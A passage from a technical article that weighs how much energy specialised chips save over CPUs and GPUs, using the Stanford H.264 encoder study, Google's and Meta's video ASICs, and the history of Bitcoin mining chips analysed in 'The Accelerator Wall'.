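The wide instructions made entropy coding only 1.1 times faster and barely changed its energy per operation. CABAC, the entropy coding method in the Stanford encoder, keeps a running estimate of how likely each bit is to be a 0 or a 1. Each bit updates the estimate, so the encoder can't process a bit until it has processed the ones before it. The work also consists mostly of decisions about what to do next, with little arithmetic to do in parallel.

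Entropy coding initially used only 1.7% of the encoder's energy, but leaving it unchanged would have capped the whole encoder's energy gain at about 59 times, even if the team had cut the other stages' energy use to zero. The team therefore replaced a loop that could output an unpredictable number of bits with one instruction that always takes the same time, plus a second loop that the processor rarely enters. Each symbol then took five instructions. Entropy coding became 17 times faster and 8 times more energy-efficient, while the other stages became 60 to 350 times more energy-efficient. At those rates, entropy coding would account for about a third of the finished encoder's energy.

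Bitcoin mining has no equivalent of this stage, because its trials are independent.

### Does the factor of 500 hold up?

In an undated note, *On "Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips"*, the programmer Fabian Giesen doubts the comparison, objecting that nobody checked whether the encoders produced equally good video. This matters because an encoder can save energy by searching less thoroughly for matches. With x264, a leading software encoder, the slowest normal setting takes nearly 100 times as much time and energy as the fastest. Even among settings fast enough for live video, the difference is at least tenfold.

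Giesen also points out that the study uses three unrelated encoders: Intel's software on a Pentium 4, the Taiwanese ASIC, and the Stanford team's own program, based on version 8.6 of the H.264 reference software. Engineers wrote the reference software to define the format correctly, not to run fast. Giesen calls it a poor encoder and argues that its wasteful methods happen to suit specialized hardware, which exaggerates the gain from adding such hardware. Better software was available, since x264 came first among the software encoders in the *Seventh MPEG-4 AVC/H.264 Video Codecs Comparison* (2011).

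The study itself has a partial answer. Hameed and colleagues report that Intel's encoder was highly optimized and took shortcuts that made its compression 20% worse, while the ASIC lost almost nothing. It still used about 2,023 millijoules per frame on the Pentium 4, or 500 times the ASIC's 4. Matching the quality in that comparison would have widened the gap. The ASIC and the Stanford program may also be closer in quality than Giesen feared, because Chen and colleagues tested their chip against an earlier version of the same reference software and found the results competitive. (The chip used a simpler form of entropy coding, so the match is not exact.)

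The objection about wasteful methods is harder to answer. Hameed and colleagues mention that sparse search, which tests only promising positions, can make the motion stages up to ten times faster. If the Stanford program didn't already use it, a tenfold saving on the 92% of the energy that went to those stages would have cut the total almost sixfold, and the gap with the ASIC would have fallen from 500 times to under 90 times.

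The ratio also depends on what the software does, and can be higher for a program that searches exhaustively, as the ASIC does. Chen and colleagues estimated that such a program would need 3.6 trillion instructions a second, or 120 billion per frame, about 14 times as many as the Stanford program used. At 140 pJ each, those instructions would take nearly 17 joules per frame, over 4,000 times the ASIC's energy. This figure is rough, because the calculation mixes instruction counts from different processors and the ASIC saves work by comparing only half the pixels at reduced precision.

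The study's own figures also give a ratio below 500. At 140 pJ each, 8.6 billion instructions use 1.2 joules per frame, about 300 times the ASIC's energy. For someone choosing between a good software encoder and a chip, 500 probably overstates the energy savings, perhaps by several times.

Energy per instruction is a much more reliable measure because it doesn't depend on how efficiently the program is written. A processor uses about 140 pJ to carry out an operation that itself needs less than 1 pJ. Later chips follow the same pattern. Dally and colleagues report that adding two 32-bit numbers takes 0.063 pJ at 28 nm, while an add instruction on an ARM processor of that generation takes over 250 pJ. That processor also uses energy to guess which instructions will come next and to reorder them, so its overhead is even larger relative to the arithmetic than in Stanford's simpler processors.

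### Spreading the overhead

A simple formula summarizes most of the Stanford team's findings. If an instruction has a fixed overhead *E* and performs *n* operations that each need energy *e*, the energy per operation is *e* + *E*/*n*. The table applies this formula, with an overhead of 140 pJ, to a small integer operation of 0.5 pJ and a floating-point operation of 5 pJ. Floating-point numbers can represent very large and very small values, and Hameed and colleagues estimate that arithmetic on them takes about ten times as much energy as small integer arithmetic.

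| Operations per instruction | Energy per small integer operation | Share that is overhead | Energy per floating-point operation | Share that is overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140.5 pJ | 99.6% | 145 pJ | 97% |
| 16 | 9.3 pJ | 95% | 13.8 pJ | 64% |
| 256 | 1.0 pJ | 52% | 5.5 pJ | 10% |

The formula underestimates the energy that wide instructions use, because it assumes they use no more energy to move data than narrow ones do. Its overhead shares for small integers are still close to the Stanford results, which were around 90% with the wide instructions and 60% to 65% in the motion stages with the specialized units.

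The more energy an operation needs, the less a designer can gain by removing the overhead around it. A processor that does ten floating-point operations per instruction would use 19 pJ per operation, less than four times the bare minimum. Nvidia's matrix instructions apply the same principle to neural networks, with far more operations per instruction.

A designer can also spread the overhead across many operations without fixing a whole algorithm in hardware. The chip design in *Convolution Engine* has 128 arithmetic units and shifting registers like those in the Stanford encoder, but a programmer can choose the operation and the size of the patch, so the chip can search for motion in video, blur photographs or pick out distinctive features in an image. On most of the tasks tested, it used 8 to 15 times less energy than a vector processor and only two to three times as much as hardware built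 for a single task.

Specialization doesn't help much when a task spends most of its energy on memory, because an ASIC has to fetch the same data. A mild example from the follow-up study is reconstructing full-color pixels from a camera sensor that records only one color at each point. The program calculates only two new values for every pixel it loads. Custom hardware reduced the energy used for arithmetic, but about 70% of the remaining instructions were for loading data, storing it or calculating its address. The energy saving over a vector processor was 8-fold, the smallest of the five tasks, while the others saved up to 50-fold.

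## How large was the gain from video chips in a real data centre?

The Stanford team counted only the energy that an encoder's own circuits use for each frame. A company that encodes video on a large scale also pays for the server around the chip, for the building, and for sending extra data whenever somebody watches a file that is larger than necessary. Google has published figures that cover most of these costs. *Warehouse-Scale Video Acceleration* (Ranganathan, Stodolsky and colleagues, 2021) describes the video coding unit (VCU), an ASIC that Google designed for YouTube and its other video services.

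### Google's video coding unit

YouTube receives hundreds of hours of video every minute. It transcodes each upload into several resolutions, because viewers' screens range from small phones to 8K televisions, and into more than one codec, because older devices can't play the newer ones. Almost every device can play H.264. The newer codec VP9 needs fewer bits for the same picture but far more computation. At the best quality settings, software takes about ten times as long to encode VP9 as H.264, according to *Video Coding Unit (VCU)* (Kuusela and Smullen, 2021). Encoding five seconds of 4K video in VP9 often took several CPU cores 15 minutes.

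Each VCU has ten encoder cores, which handle both H.264 and VP9, and three decoder cores. Motion search needs the most data, so each encoder core keeps a 768 by 192 pixel window of the earlier frame in memory beside the search circuits. For VP9, this means the core loads each pixel from the chip's external memory at most twice per frame. The core also compresses the frames it stores there, which halves the traffic for reading them back. Memory bandwidth was still the tightest limit on the design, since a fully busy chip needs 27 to 37 gigabytes per second and its memory channels supply about 36.

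Google puts 20 VCUs in each server, two to a card. The server's CPUs mostly move data and run the control software, which Google kept programmable.

### The benchmark

Ranganathan and colleagues tested the chip on vbench, a public set of 15 videos, and measured speed in millions of pixels encoded per second (Mpix/s). They used two-pass encoding, in which the encoder first goes through the whole video to measure how complex each frame is, then allocates bits accordingly on the second pass. This is slower than one-pass encoding but gives better quality, and it suits uploads, which don't have to appear instantly.

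| System | H.264, Mpix/s | VP9, Mpix/s | H.264 work per TCO | VP9 work per TCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with two Intel Skylake CPUs | 714 | 154 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| The same with 4 Nvidia T4 GPUs | 2,484 | no figure | 1.5× | no figure |
| The same with 8 VCUs (4 cards) | 5,973 | 6,122 | 4.4× | 20.8× |
| The same with 20 VCUs (10 cards) | 14,932 | 15,306 | 7.0× | 33.3× |

The total cost of ownership (TCO) here includes three years of running costs. Google keeps the details of its method confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the total includes any of the cost of designing the chip.

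A single VCU encodes H.264 slightly faster than the whole CPU server, and VP9 as fast as five such servers. The full VCU machine encodes 21 times as much H.264 video as the CPU server and 99 times as much VP9, at about three times the cost.

The VCU machine also does 6.7 times as much H.264 work per watt as the CPU server. For VP9 the factor is 68.9, but there the VCUs were producing several resolutions at once, which suits them better. The team subtracted the CPU server's idle power, which makes the CPUs look more efficient than they are. Even so, 6.7 is far below the 500-fold energy gap in the Stanford study. Google's baseline was well-tuned software on modern CPUs, and its measurement covered complete systems.

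### Where "20 to 33 times" comes from

The paper's headline result is a 20- to 33-fold gain in efficiency over Google's earlier, well-tuned system, which used CPUs without accelerators. Both figures are for VP9. The gain was 20-fold with four accelerator cards in the server and 33-fold with ten. For H.264, it was 4.4-fold with four cards and 7.0-fold with ten.

The VCU encodes VP9 about as fast as H.264, but the CPU is 4.6 times slower at VP9, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between 7 and 33. VP9 gives the encoder more ways to describe each block, and a CPU has to run extra instructions to try them. A chip designer can add circuits that try them in parallel, which makes the chip bigger but not necessarily slower. An ASIC's lead over software therefore tends to grow with the amount of computation a codec needs, provided the work can run in parallel.

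The 33-fold saving for VP9 is also relative to a partly hypothetical baseline, because Google couldn't afford to encode every upload in VP9 before the VCU. It encoded only the most popular videos that way, some time after upload, on cheap spare CPU capacity. In practice, the VCU let Google produce VP9 for all uploads, in files about 30% smaller than software H.264 files of the same quality.

The range comes from the benchmark, although the abstract presents it as a result from live work. In production, each VCU encoded about 400 Mpix/s when producing several resolutions at once, compared with more than 900 in the benchmark. The team attributes the difference to the time spent moving video on and off the machine and to a different mix of resolutions. CPUs would also lose some speed for these reasons, and the team says the ratio between hardware and software stayed similar. But Google had already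 stopped encoding in software, so there was no side-by-side measurement.

### The GPUs had video encoders too

The twenty-VCU machine did about 4.7 times as much H.264 work per dollar as the GPU machine (7.0 / 1.5). With four cards in each machine, the VCU machine did 2.9 times as much per dollar.

Nvidia's GPUs contain a fixed-function video encoder called NVENC, which is separate from the programmable cores on the same chip. Ranganathan and colleagues don't say which circuits did the encoding on the T4s, but they almost certainly used NVENC. They moved all the transcoding onto the GPUs through FFmpeg, an open-source video program that supports NVENC. They also say that GPUs of the time had encoder cores for H.264 and H.265 but only decoders for VP9, which would explain the missing VP9 figure.

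The T4's speed fits this explanation too. *Evaluation of Hardware-based Video Encoders on Modern GPUs for UHD Live-Streaming* (Arunruangsirilert and Katto, 2025) tested the built-in encoder of a GeForce card from the T4's generation. The encoder processed 56 frames of 4K H.264 per second at its highest quality setting, or about 467 Mpix/s. Each T4 in Google's test reached 621 Mpix/s.

Google was therefore comparing two fixed-function encoders. GPU makers had already built this specialization into their chips, and a VCU was only 1.2 times as fast as a T4 (747 Mpix/s against 621). The VCU's advantage was mostly its lower cost. The table's ratios imply that each T4 added about a third of the CPU server's TCO, while each VCU added about a tenth. A T4 buyer pays for thousands of arithmetic units that video encoding doesn't use, and for Nvidia's profit margin.

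The VCUs also gained from spreading the cost of a server over more cards. By the same arithmetic, a server with ten T4s would do about twice as much work per dollar as the CPU, and the VCU machine's advantage over the T4 machine would fall from 4.7 times to 3.5 times.

### Compression quality at launch and later

An encoder can save time by producing larger files, which speed and cost figures don't show. Engineers usually compare encoders by encoding the same videos at several bitrates, measuring how closely each result matches the original, and calculating how many more or fewer bits one encoder needs for equal quality. They call the average difference the BD-rate.

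On the benchmark, the VCU needed 11.5% more bits than the software encoder libx264 for H.264, and 18% more than libvpx for VP9. The pipeline couldn't easily include some techniques that software uses, such as trellis quantization, which compares many combinations of rounding choices.

So the VCU and the CPU didn't do quite the same job in the speed test. If the CPU had been allowed 11.5% more bits, it could have run at a faster setting, and the VCU's lead would have been smaller.

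The launch figures understate what the chip could do, because Google later closed the gap with software encoders without changing the silicon. The software that decides how many bits each frame gets runs on the server's CPUs, and Google kept improving it. Engineers chose better patterns of frame types, let the encoder refer to more earlier frames, made better use of the chip's statistics, borrowed ideas from the software encoders and used automated tuning. Ranganathan and colleagues tracked the difference for about 16 months and report that the VCU eventually needed fewer bits than software for equal quality, even though the software encoders were improving too. In their slides, Kuusela and Smullen claim only near-parity.

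The GPU comparison lacks this check because the team gives no quality measurements for the T4s. It cites earlier tests in which GPU encoders matched only the faster and medium settings of libx264. If the T4s' files were larger, the VCU's real advantage was more than 4.7 times. Kuusela and Smullen say existing hardware encoders needed up to five times as many bits, but their example is a typical phone encoder, which has to use much less silicon and power than one in a data centre.

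### Meta's chip and a better software baseline

Meta introduced its own video ASIC, the Meta Scalable Video Processor (MSVP), in 2023. It encodes H.264 and VP9, and each module draws about 10 watts. Meta's engineers accounted for quality better than Google's did, because they chose software settings that matched the chip's compression before comparing speeds.

*Efficient video processing at scale using MSVP* (2023) compared an Intel Xeon server with a server that had the same CPU and twelve MSVP chips. Both transcoded the same 83 videos of the kind that users upload, each into six resolutions at eight quality levels.

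| MSVP encoder | Software of similar quality | Speed gain of the MSVP server |
|---|---|---|
| H.264 | libx264, medium setting | 7.8× |
| VP9 | libvpx, speed 2 | 50× |
| VP9 | SVT-AV1, preset 11 | 3.8× |

These are gains in speed per server, so they don't account for the price or power of the twelve extra chips. On H.264, each module did about two-thirds as much work as the server's CPU. The CPU in the MSVP server was 10% to 15% busy, which left most of it free for other jobs.

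SVT-AV1 is an open-source encoder for AV1, a newer codec than VP9. At preset 11, one of its faster settings, it compressed about as well as the MSVP's VP9 encoder. The chip's lead over it was under 4 times, compared with 50 times over libvpx, partly because libvpx is so slow. The drop is approximate, since the two comparisons may not use the same MSVP setting. A company whose viewers can all play AV1 should therefore expect a gain closer to 4 times than to 50.

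Meta uses the chip for only part of its video encoding. It wrote in March 2026 that it processes over a billion video uploads a day and runs the MSVP alongside software pipelines. An interview in Streaming Media's *How Meta Transcodes Video in the Cloud* describes how Meta divided the work in 2025. The MSVP encoded each new upload, where speed mattered most. If a video became popular, Meta encoded it again in software with SVT-AV1, because a smaller file saved bandwidth over millions of views. The chip also ran quick trial encodings to find the best resolutions and quality levels for the software encoding. Meta encoded most live video in software.

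### Rated speed and quality settings

Hardware encoders also have faster and slower settings, and speed can vary more between these settings than between competing products. Each VCU core can encode 4K video at 60 frames per second, or about 5,000 Mpix/s for the whole chip. In the two-pass benchmark, the chip encoded 750 to 980 Mpix/s. The MSVP encodes 4K video at 60 frames per second at its standard quality but only 15 at its highest.

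This makes makers' specifications hard to compare. *Efficient video processing at scale using MSVP* lists three rivals, whose ratings convert to pixels as follows:

- AMD's Alveo MA35D, a dedicated video card, has a rating of 32 streams of 1080p video at 60 frames per second, or about 4,000 Mpix/s.
- Intel's Flex series GPU has a rating of 36 such streams in H.265, or about 4,500 Mpix/s.
- Nvidia's Ada generation of GPUs, with three built-in encoders, has a rating of 107 streams of AV1 at 30 frames per second, or about 6,700 Mpix/s.

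On these numbers, the encoders built into a GPU are faster than AMD's dedicated card. But Nvidia's rating is for cloud gaming, where low delay matters more than small files, and none of the three ratings comes with a quality level.

### What GPU encoders gain today

Arunruangsirilert and Katto matched quality more carefully. They found the slowest software settings at which a high-end laptop CPU could still encode 1080p video at 60 frames per second, fast enough for live streaming, and compared the results with those of hardware encoders. On VMAF, a 100-point quality score developed by Netflix, Intel's hardware scored 0.51 points higher than software on average and Nvidia's 0.38 points higher. Qualcomm's phone encoders scored 6.8 points lower. Software at slower settings produced better pictures than any of the hardware.

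The whole laptop drew 85 to 102 watts with software encoding, depending on the codec, and 28 to 40 watts with hardware encoding, a 2.3- to 3.2-fold reduction. The gain for the encoder alone must be larger, since these totals include everything else in the laptop. With the software at the same settings as in the laptop test, Nvidia's encoder processed 4K video 1.4 times as fast as software on a 12-core desktop CPU for H.265, and 2.7 times as fast for AV1. Software can be faster than the hardware if quality doesn't matter. At its fastest setting, libx264 encoded 157 frames of 4K per second, more than twice as many as Nvidia's encoder at its highest quality.

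Comparing a CPU with a fixed-function video encoder on the same phone chip removes the effect of better transistors, because both are made on the same process node. *More is Different* (2022) reports tests on a server built from such chips. The encoder handled 2.5 times as many live streams per watt as the CPU for simple videos, and 4.7 to 5.5 times as many for complex, high-resolution ones. The phone software did not allow proper control of video quality, so the comparison is less exact than Meta's.

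Nvidia has recently moved some encoding work back to programmable hardware. Arunruangsirilert and Katto (2026), in *Evolution of NVENC Efficiency*, found that the standard encoding mode uses at most 2% of the GPU's main cores, as expected if the fixed-function block does the work. A newer "ultra high quality" mode shares the work with those cores and uses up to 18% of them. It also lets the encoder refer to more frames, including later ones, so it must wait for those frames to arrive.

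At the slowest setting on Nvidia's current Blackwell generation, the new mode cut the size of AV1 files by 18.6% at equal quality, but encoding speed fell from 104 to 46 frames per second at 4K. Since the card also drew more power, it used about 2.6 times as much energy per frame. On an older Ada card, the delay between camera and screen rose from about 0.1 seconds to more than 0.6, even at the fastest setting. That is too long for games and video calls, but it doesn't matter for video that is recorded and watched later.

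### Video chips for hire

Companies too small to design their own video chips can now rent servers that contain them. The cloud provider Akamai offers servers with video ASICs made by NETINT. *Comparing Video Processing Units (VPUs), GPUs, and CPUs* (Presland, 2025) reports that early customers ran 30 streams at once on these servers, compared with two to four on Akamai's CPU plans, a gain of 7.5 to 15 times per rented server. These figures come from Akamai, which sells the service, and they don't include the prices or video quality levels needed to calculate the gain per dollar.

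The measurements above are all for the first generation of the VCU. 9to5Google (2021) reported that Google was already rolling out a second generation, focused on AV1, in April 2021.

Intel has built a fixed-function video transcoding accelerator into a version of its Xeon 6 server processor. Dixon, a performance engineer at the company, says this version does up to 14 times more video work per watt than earlier generations. If independent tests confirm this, a future video ASIC will be compared with a much stronger CPU baseline than Google's 2021 chip was.

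## Did the chips keep improving once the algorithm was frozen?

The best mining machines of 2026 use about 800 times less energy per hash than the first mining ASICs of early 2013 (9.45 J/TH against 7,580 J/TH). Since the algorithm stayed the same, the gain must have come from better transistors, better use of them, or both. GPU makers can buy the new transistors too, so only better use of them would widen an ASIC's lead over GPUs.

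### Separating design from transistors

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, estimated how much each source contributed for four kinds of chip. They call the design part the chip specialization return (CSR):

CSR = total gain of the chip / gain from its physical properties alone

The gain can be in speed, speed per area or work per joule, as long as the numerator and denominator use the same measure. The physical properties include the number of transistors, how fast they switch and how much energy they use. If a new chip does 12 times as much work as an old one, and its transistors alone would have given a factor of 10, the CSR has risen by a factor of 1.2. If that factor is below 1, the designers got less out of the new transistors than their predecessors got out of the old ones.

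CSR covers everything above the transistor level, such as better algorithms, software, or circuit layouts, or a switch from FPGAs to ASICs.

The denominator is hard to measure, partly because makers of specialized chips don't always publish transistor counts. Fuchs and Wentzlaff therefore estimated it with a model built from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate the number of transistors from the chip's area and process node. Dividing the area in square millimetres by the square of the node in nanometres gives a density factor *D*. The datasheets fit a count of about 4.99 billion × *D*^0.877.
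2. Estimate how many of those transistors can be active at once, given the clock speed and the power limit. A large modern chip would overheat if all of them switched together.
3. Apply published equations for how speed and energy use change from node to node.

The power limit greatly reduces the gains from large chips. By this model, an 800 mm² chip at 5 nm could have about 1,000 times the throughput of a 25 mm² chip at 45 nm, but only about 300 times if limited to 800 watts.

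### How much of the Bitcoin gain came from design

For Bitcoin, Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared mining ASICs introduced between the end of 2012 and mid-2016 by hashes per second per square millimetre. The best 16 nm chip achieved 510 times the rate of the first 130 nm chip. In their model, better transistors account for a factor of 307, which leaves about 1.7 for design (510 / 307). The design factor did not grow over the last two years of the period.

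For chips of equal area, going from 130 nm to 16 nm multiplies *D* by 66 and the estimated number of transistors by 39. Dividing 307 by 39 leaves a factor of about 8, which presumably comes from faster switching.

The gain from the original move to ASICs was far larger. The best mining ASICs did about 600,000 times as many hashes per unit of chip area as an AMD Athlon 64 CPU, and almost 600 times as many as the first ASICs. The first ASICs must therefore have done about 1,000 times as many as the CPU. Better transistors can't explain that difference, because the first ASICs used a 130 nm process, which was no newer than the processes AMD used for the Athlon 64.

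The CSR for work per joule followed a less regular pattern. It rose among the early chips at 130 and 110 nm, then fell sharply as makers jumped from 110 nm to 28 nm within 15 months. The 28 nm chips were still much more efficient than the older ones, but their designers had not yet learned to make full use of the new transistors. The CSR then rose again among the 28 nm and 16 nm chips.

Mining machines built on the same 28 nm process became about four times as energy-efficient between late 2013 and September 2015. Lower voltage probably explains part of this gain. It also slows the chip, so each square millimetre does less work, which could be one reason the design gain per area was flat in those years. Since electricity is miners' main running cost, the factor of 1.7 may therefore understate what designers achieved for them.

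### Video decoders, graphics cards and neural networks

Fuchs and Wentzlaff made the same calculation for three other tasks.

| Task and chips | Total gain | Change in CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining on ASICs, speed per area | 510× | 1.7× |
| Video decoding on ASICs, speed | 64× | below 1× for the best chips |
| Game graphics on GPUs | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× |
| Image recognition on FPGAs, speed | 9–24× | up to 6× |

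A video decoder turns a compressed file back into pictures. The format specifies the output exactly, so designers have less freedom than with an encoder, where they can choose how hard to search. The comparison covers twelve chips described between 2006 and 2017. The fastest decoded 64 times as many pixels per second as the slowest, and the most efficient decoded 34 times as many per joule. But the fastest chip, made at 40 nm, had about 36 times as many transistors as the slowest, made at 180 nm, so it did only 1.8 times as much work per transistor. That is apparently less than the faster switching alone should have given.

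For graphics, the pair used results from 24 games and found that Nvidia's 16 nm Pascal design had roughly the same CSR as its 65 nm Tesla design, which was several generations older. The first design on a new node tended to have a lower CSR than the last design on the old one, and later designs on the new node recovered the loss. GPU designers, like the makers of mining chips, needed time to learn each new process.

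Neural networks were the exception. Researchers implemented two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, on FPGAs made at 28 and 20 nm. Within about four years, the speed of the published designs rose 24-fold for AlexNet and 9-fold for VGG-16, which is larger and harder to fit on an FPGA. Some of the gain came from new algorithms, such as the Winograd transform used by one team, which rearranges the calculation for small image filters to use fewer multiplications.

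Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute this to the field being young and expect its CSR to level off as well. Even here, the fastest designs were ahead because they used more of the FPGA's circuits, and their CSR was no higher.

### One large jump, then the transistors

The Bitcoin data cover CPUs, GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs. The authors concluded from them that moving a task to a new kind of chip gives one large jump in CSR, after which gains come mostly from better transistors. Each of their other comparisons covers only one kind of chip, so it can't show such a jump, but the gains in video decoding and graphics also came mostly from better transistors. An ASIC maker whose CSR stays constant can keep its lead over GPUs but not widen it, provided GPU makers use the same transistors equally well.

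In their article for SIGARCH, they explain that there are only so many ways to lay out a fixed calculation on a fixed number of transistors, and each good idea works only once. They name three traits that lead designers to run out of ideas: the task is simple and fixed, its gains come mainly from adding parallel circuits, and engineers have studied it for a long time. These traits also make a task suitable for an ASIC, so the tasks with the largest initial gains may have the least left to gain afterwards.

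*The Accelerator Wall* supports this with a theoretical argument. Any calculation is a network of operations, some of which need the results of others. Once every operation that could run at the same time has its own circuit, adding more circuits doesn't help. The longest chain of dependent operations then determines how long the calculation takes, unless the designer merges some of them. At the extreme, a designer could replace the whole calculation with a table of answers, but each additional input bit doubles the table's size. A table covering every value of Bitcoin's 32-bit nonce would need 4.3 billion entries for each header, and filling it in would be the same work as mining.

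Fuchs and Wentzlaff also simulated ASICs for 16 tasks, from encryption to sorting, on nodes from 45 to 5 nm. Splitting the work among parallel circuits contributed most to speed, and better transistors contributed most to energy efficiency. Adding parallel circuits requires more transistors, so both gains depend on continued progress in manufacturing.

Later accounts of the mining industry agree. Fidelity's *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines* reports that mining chips have kept mostly the same blueprint since 2014, and that the largest efficiency gains came from TSMC's improved manufacturing processes, with only small gains from design. Intel, which briefly made mining chips, more than doubled their chip-level efficiency from one generation to the next, though TechInsights' *Intel Blockscale Boosts Mining Profit* reports that the two generations had similar architectures,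 both with unrolled loops.

### AsicBoost

AsicBoost is a rare example of an algorithmic improvement to a frozen task. Miners have to produce the hashes that Bitcoin's rules define, but they can calculate them in any way. AsicBoost lets several trials share part of the computation.

Before its 64 rounds of mixing, SHA-256 expands each 512-bit chunk of data into 64 words of 32 bits, one for each round. These words depend only on the chunk. The mixing also depends on the running state, which for the header's second chunk starts from the midstate, the result of processing the first chunk. A miner can therefore do the following:

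1. Prepare several headers with different first chunks but identical second chunks, for example by changing spare bits in the version number, which is in the first chunk.
2. Calculate the midstate of each header once.
3. For each nonce, expand the second chunk once and use the same 64 words to finish the first hash of every header.

With four headers, the chip does this expansion once instead of four times. But it still has to do the mixing separately for each header, as well as the whole second SHA-256, because the input to that second hash is different in every trial. This limits the saving, however many headers share the expansion.

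Fuchs and Wentzlaff put the improvement at a one-time 20%. That would take a machine from 12 J/TH to 10 J/TH, which is small compared with the 800-fold gain since 2013.

### Testing the 2019 forecast

Fuchs and Wentzlaff also projected how good each kind of chip could become at 5 nm, which industry roadmaps then treated as the last node. They fitted two curves to the best existing chips, where *P* is the physical potential from the transistor model and *a* and *b* are constants:

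- **Linear:** gain = *a* × *P* + *b*. Designers keep turning better transistors into better results at a constant rate.
- **Logarithmic:** gain = *a* × log *P* + *b*. Each doubling of the physical potential adds the same fixed amount, so the returns shrink.

For mining ASICs, the linear curve gives 82.1 billion hashes per joule (GH/J), or 12.2 joules per terahash (J/TH), and the logarithmic curve gives 24.4 GH/J, or 41 J/TH. The pair thought the logarithmic curve generally fitted the energy data better.

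| Projection or product | Measured at | J/TH | GH/J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic projection for 5 nm | – | 41 | 24 |
| Linear projection for 5 nm | – | 12.2 | 82 |
| Bitdeer SEAL01 chip, 2024 | chip | 18.1 | 55 |
| Antminer S21 XP Hydro | machine | 12 | 83 |
| Antminer S23, air-cooled | machine | 11 | 91 |
| Antminer S23 Hydro | machine | 9.5 | 105 |
| SEALMINER A4 Ultra Hydro | machine | 9.45 | 106 |
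| Bitdeer SEAL04-1 chip, low-voltage test | chip | 6–7 | 143–167 |

The S21 XP Hydro is the cleanest test because Smid's *The Next Squeeze in Bitcoin Mining Isn’t Power. It’s Silicon* places the S21 series on TSMC's 5 nm process. The machine's efficiency almost exactly matches the linear projection and is 3.4 times what the logarithmic projection predicts.

The S23 Hydro exceeds the linear projection by 28%, but its chip's node is uncertain. Smid expects Bitmain's machines below 10 J/TH to use TSMC's advanced processes but doesn't name one for the S23. If the chip is on a newer node than 5 nm, the machine's extra efficiency isn't evidence against the projection. Smid puts Bitdeer's machines at 4 nm, a refinement of TSMC's 5 nm process. If that includes the A4, Bitdeer beat the projection with transistors only slightly better than the 5 nm ones the projection is based on.

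The forecast that 5 nm would be the last node was wrong. By 2023, MicroBT was selling a miner with a 3 nm chip made by Samsung, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's First 3nm GAA Chip Found in Cryptominer*. Wang's *Samsung reportedly secures 2nm chip orders from crypto miners MicroBT and Canaan* describes unconfirmed orders for 2 nm chips. But new nodes may now bring much smaller gains. Samsung says its 2 nm process improves energy efficiency by up to 8%, presumably compared with its 3 nm process, according to All About Industries' *Chinese Order Supports Samsung's 2-Nanometer Plans*. By comparison, the move from 28 nm to 16 nm cut the energy per operation by a factor of 2.2.

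Water cooling might also explain some of the S23 Hydro's efficiency, since cooler transistors leak less current and the machine needs no fans. But D-Central's *The Next Generation of Bitcoin Mining Hardware* lists the air-cooled S23 at 11 J/TH, which is still 11% better than the linear projection. Bitdeer's machines also suggest cooling isn't decisive, since Bitdeer gives the same 10.9 J/TH for the air-cooled A4 Pro Air and the water-cooled A4 Pro Hydro. The A4 Ultra Hydro probably gets its 9.45 J/TH from a lower voltage or better-than-average chips.

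The difference between a chip and a finished machine is larger. Bitdeer (2025) announced 9.7 J/TH for its SEAL03 chip in an "ultra power-saving mode" at low voltage. According to the company's annual report, the A3 machines that contain this chip use 12.5 to 14 J/TH. Bitdeer (2026) then reported 6 to 7 J/TH for the SEAL04-1 chip in a similar test, while the A4 machines use 9.45 to 10.9 J/TH. A machine also loses energy in its power supply and control electronics, and its owner may run the chips faster than in the test to get more hashes from each one. Together these effects add roughly 30% to 80% to the energy per hash measured in the chip test.

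The 2019 projection probably refers to chips rather than complete machines. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected a further 1.4- to 5-fold gain in efficiency, which implies that the best miner in their data did about 17 GH/J, or 60 J/TH. The complete Antminer S9, a leading miner on the same 16 nm node, used 98 J/TH. Compared chip with chip, the SEAL04-1 is about 1.7 to 2 times as efficient as even the linear projection, but only in its most efficient mode.

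So the logarithmic projection, which the authors thought fit energy better, was far too pessimistic, and the linear one was close for machines at 5 nm. The linear result is consistent with their main finding because it assumes that designers keep making about equally good use of each new generation of transistors, so most of the gain still comes from the transistors.

Bitdeer has tried to improve on this through circuit design. A chip normally discards the electric charge it uses to switch a transistor, and Bitdeer planned to reuse each charge four to six times. According to Fidelity, Bitdeer expected the A4 to reach 5 J/TH this way, but the best A4 uses nearly twice that. In January 2026 the company was still developing a second version of the chip, the SEAL04-2. Even if the technique succeeds, it may not widen mining chips' lead over GPUs, because Bitdeer expects it to work in GPUs too.

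### Problems with the transistor baseline

The two projection curves are too far apart to give a useful forecast by themselves. For Bitcoin, they differ by a factor of 3.4 in energy efficiency and nearly 9 in speed per area, and for video decoders they differ by a factor of 25 in speed.

The estimates of past gains assume that CPUs and GPUs are a fair guide to what transistors can do in a mining chip. CPUs and GPUs use much of their area for SRAM, a fast on-chip memory, but James reports in *TSMC Goes Big, Samsung Small at 3 nm* that the 3 nm mining chip has none. SRAM and logic circuits don't shrink at the same rate, so a formula based on CPUs and GPUs may misjudge how many transistors a mining chip gains from a new node. Nearly all of a mining chip's circuits also switch every clock cycle, while much of a CPU is idle at any moment. These differences would distort a comparison of two mining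 chips only if the resulting error varied from node to node, because an equal error in both would cancel out.

The model also doesn't take a chip's actual operating voltage as an input, so when a miner lowers the voltage to save energy, the model probably counts much of the saving as better design.

The mining-chip model by Khazraee and colleagues predicts a 20-fold energy saving from moving a design from 130 nm to 16 nm. The energy efficiency of real machines improved 77-fold between ASICMiner's first product and the S9, which leaves a factor of about 4 for design, though some of that only made up for ASICMiner's haste. By this estimate, design contributed more to the energy savings than Fuchs and Wentzlaff calculate, but most of the gain still came from better transistors.

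## What happened when the algorithm changed?

Bitcoin's mining algorithm has never changed, so miners could buy fixed-function chips with little risk that it would. Developers of other cryptocurrencies chose algorithms meant to give ASICs as little advantage as possible, and some changed the algorithm when ASICs appeared anyway. Video encoding chips face a milder version of this problem, because a new format arrives every several years but the old ones stay in use.

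### Why some coins try to keep ASICs out

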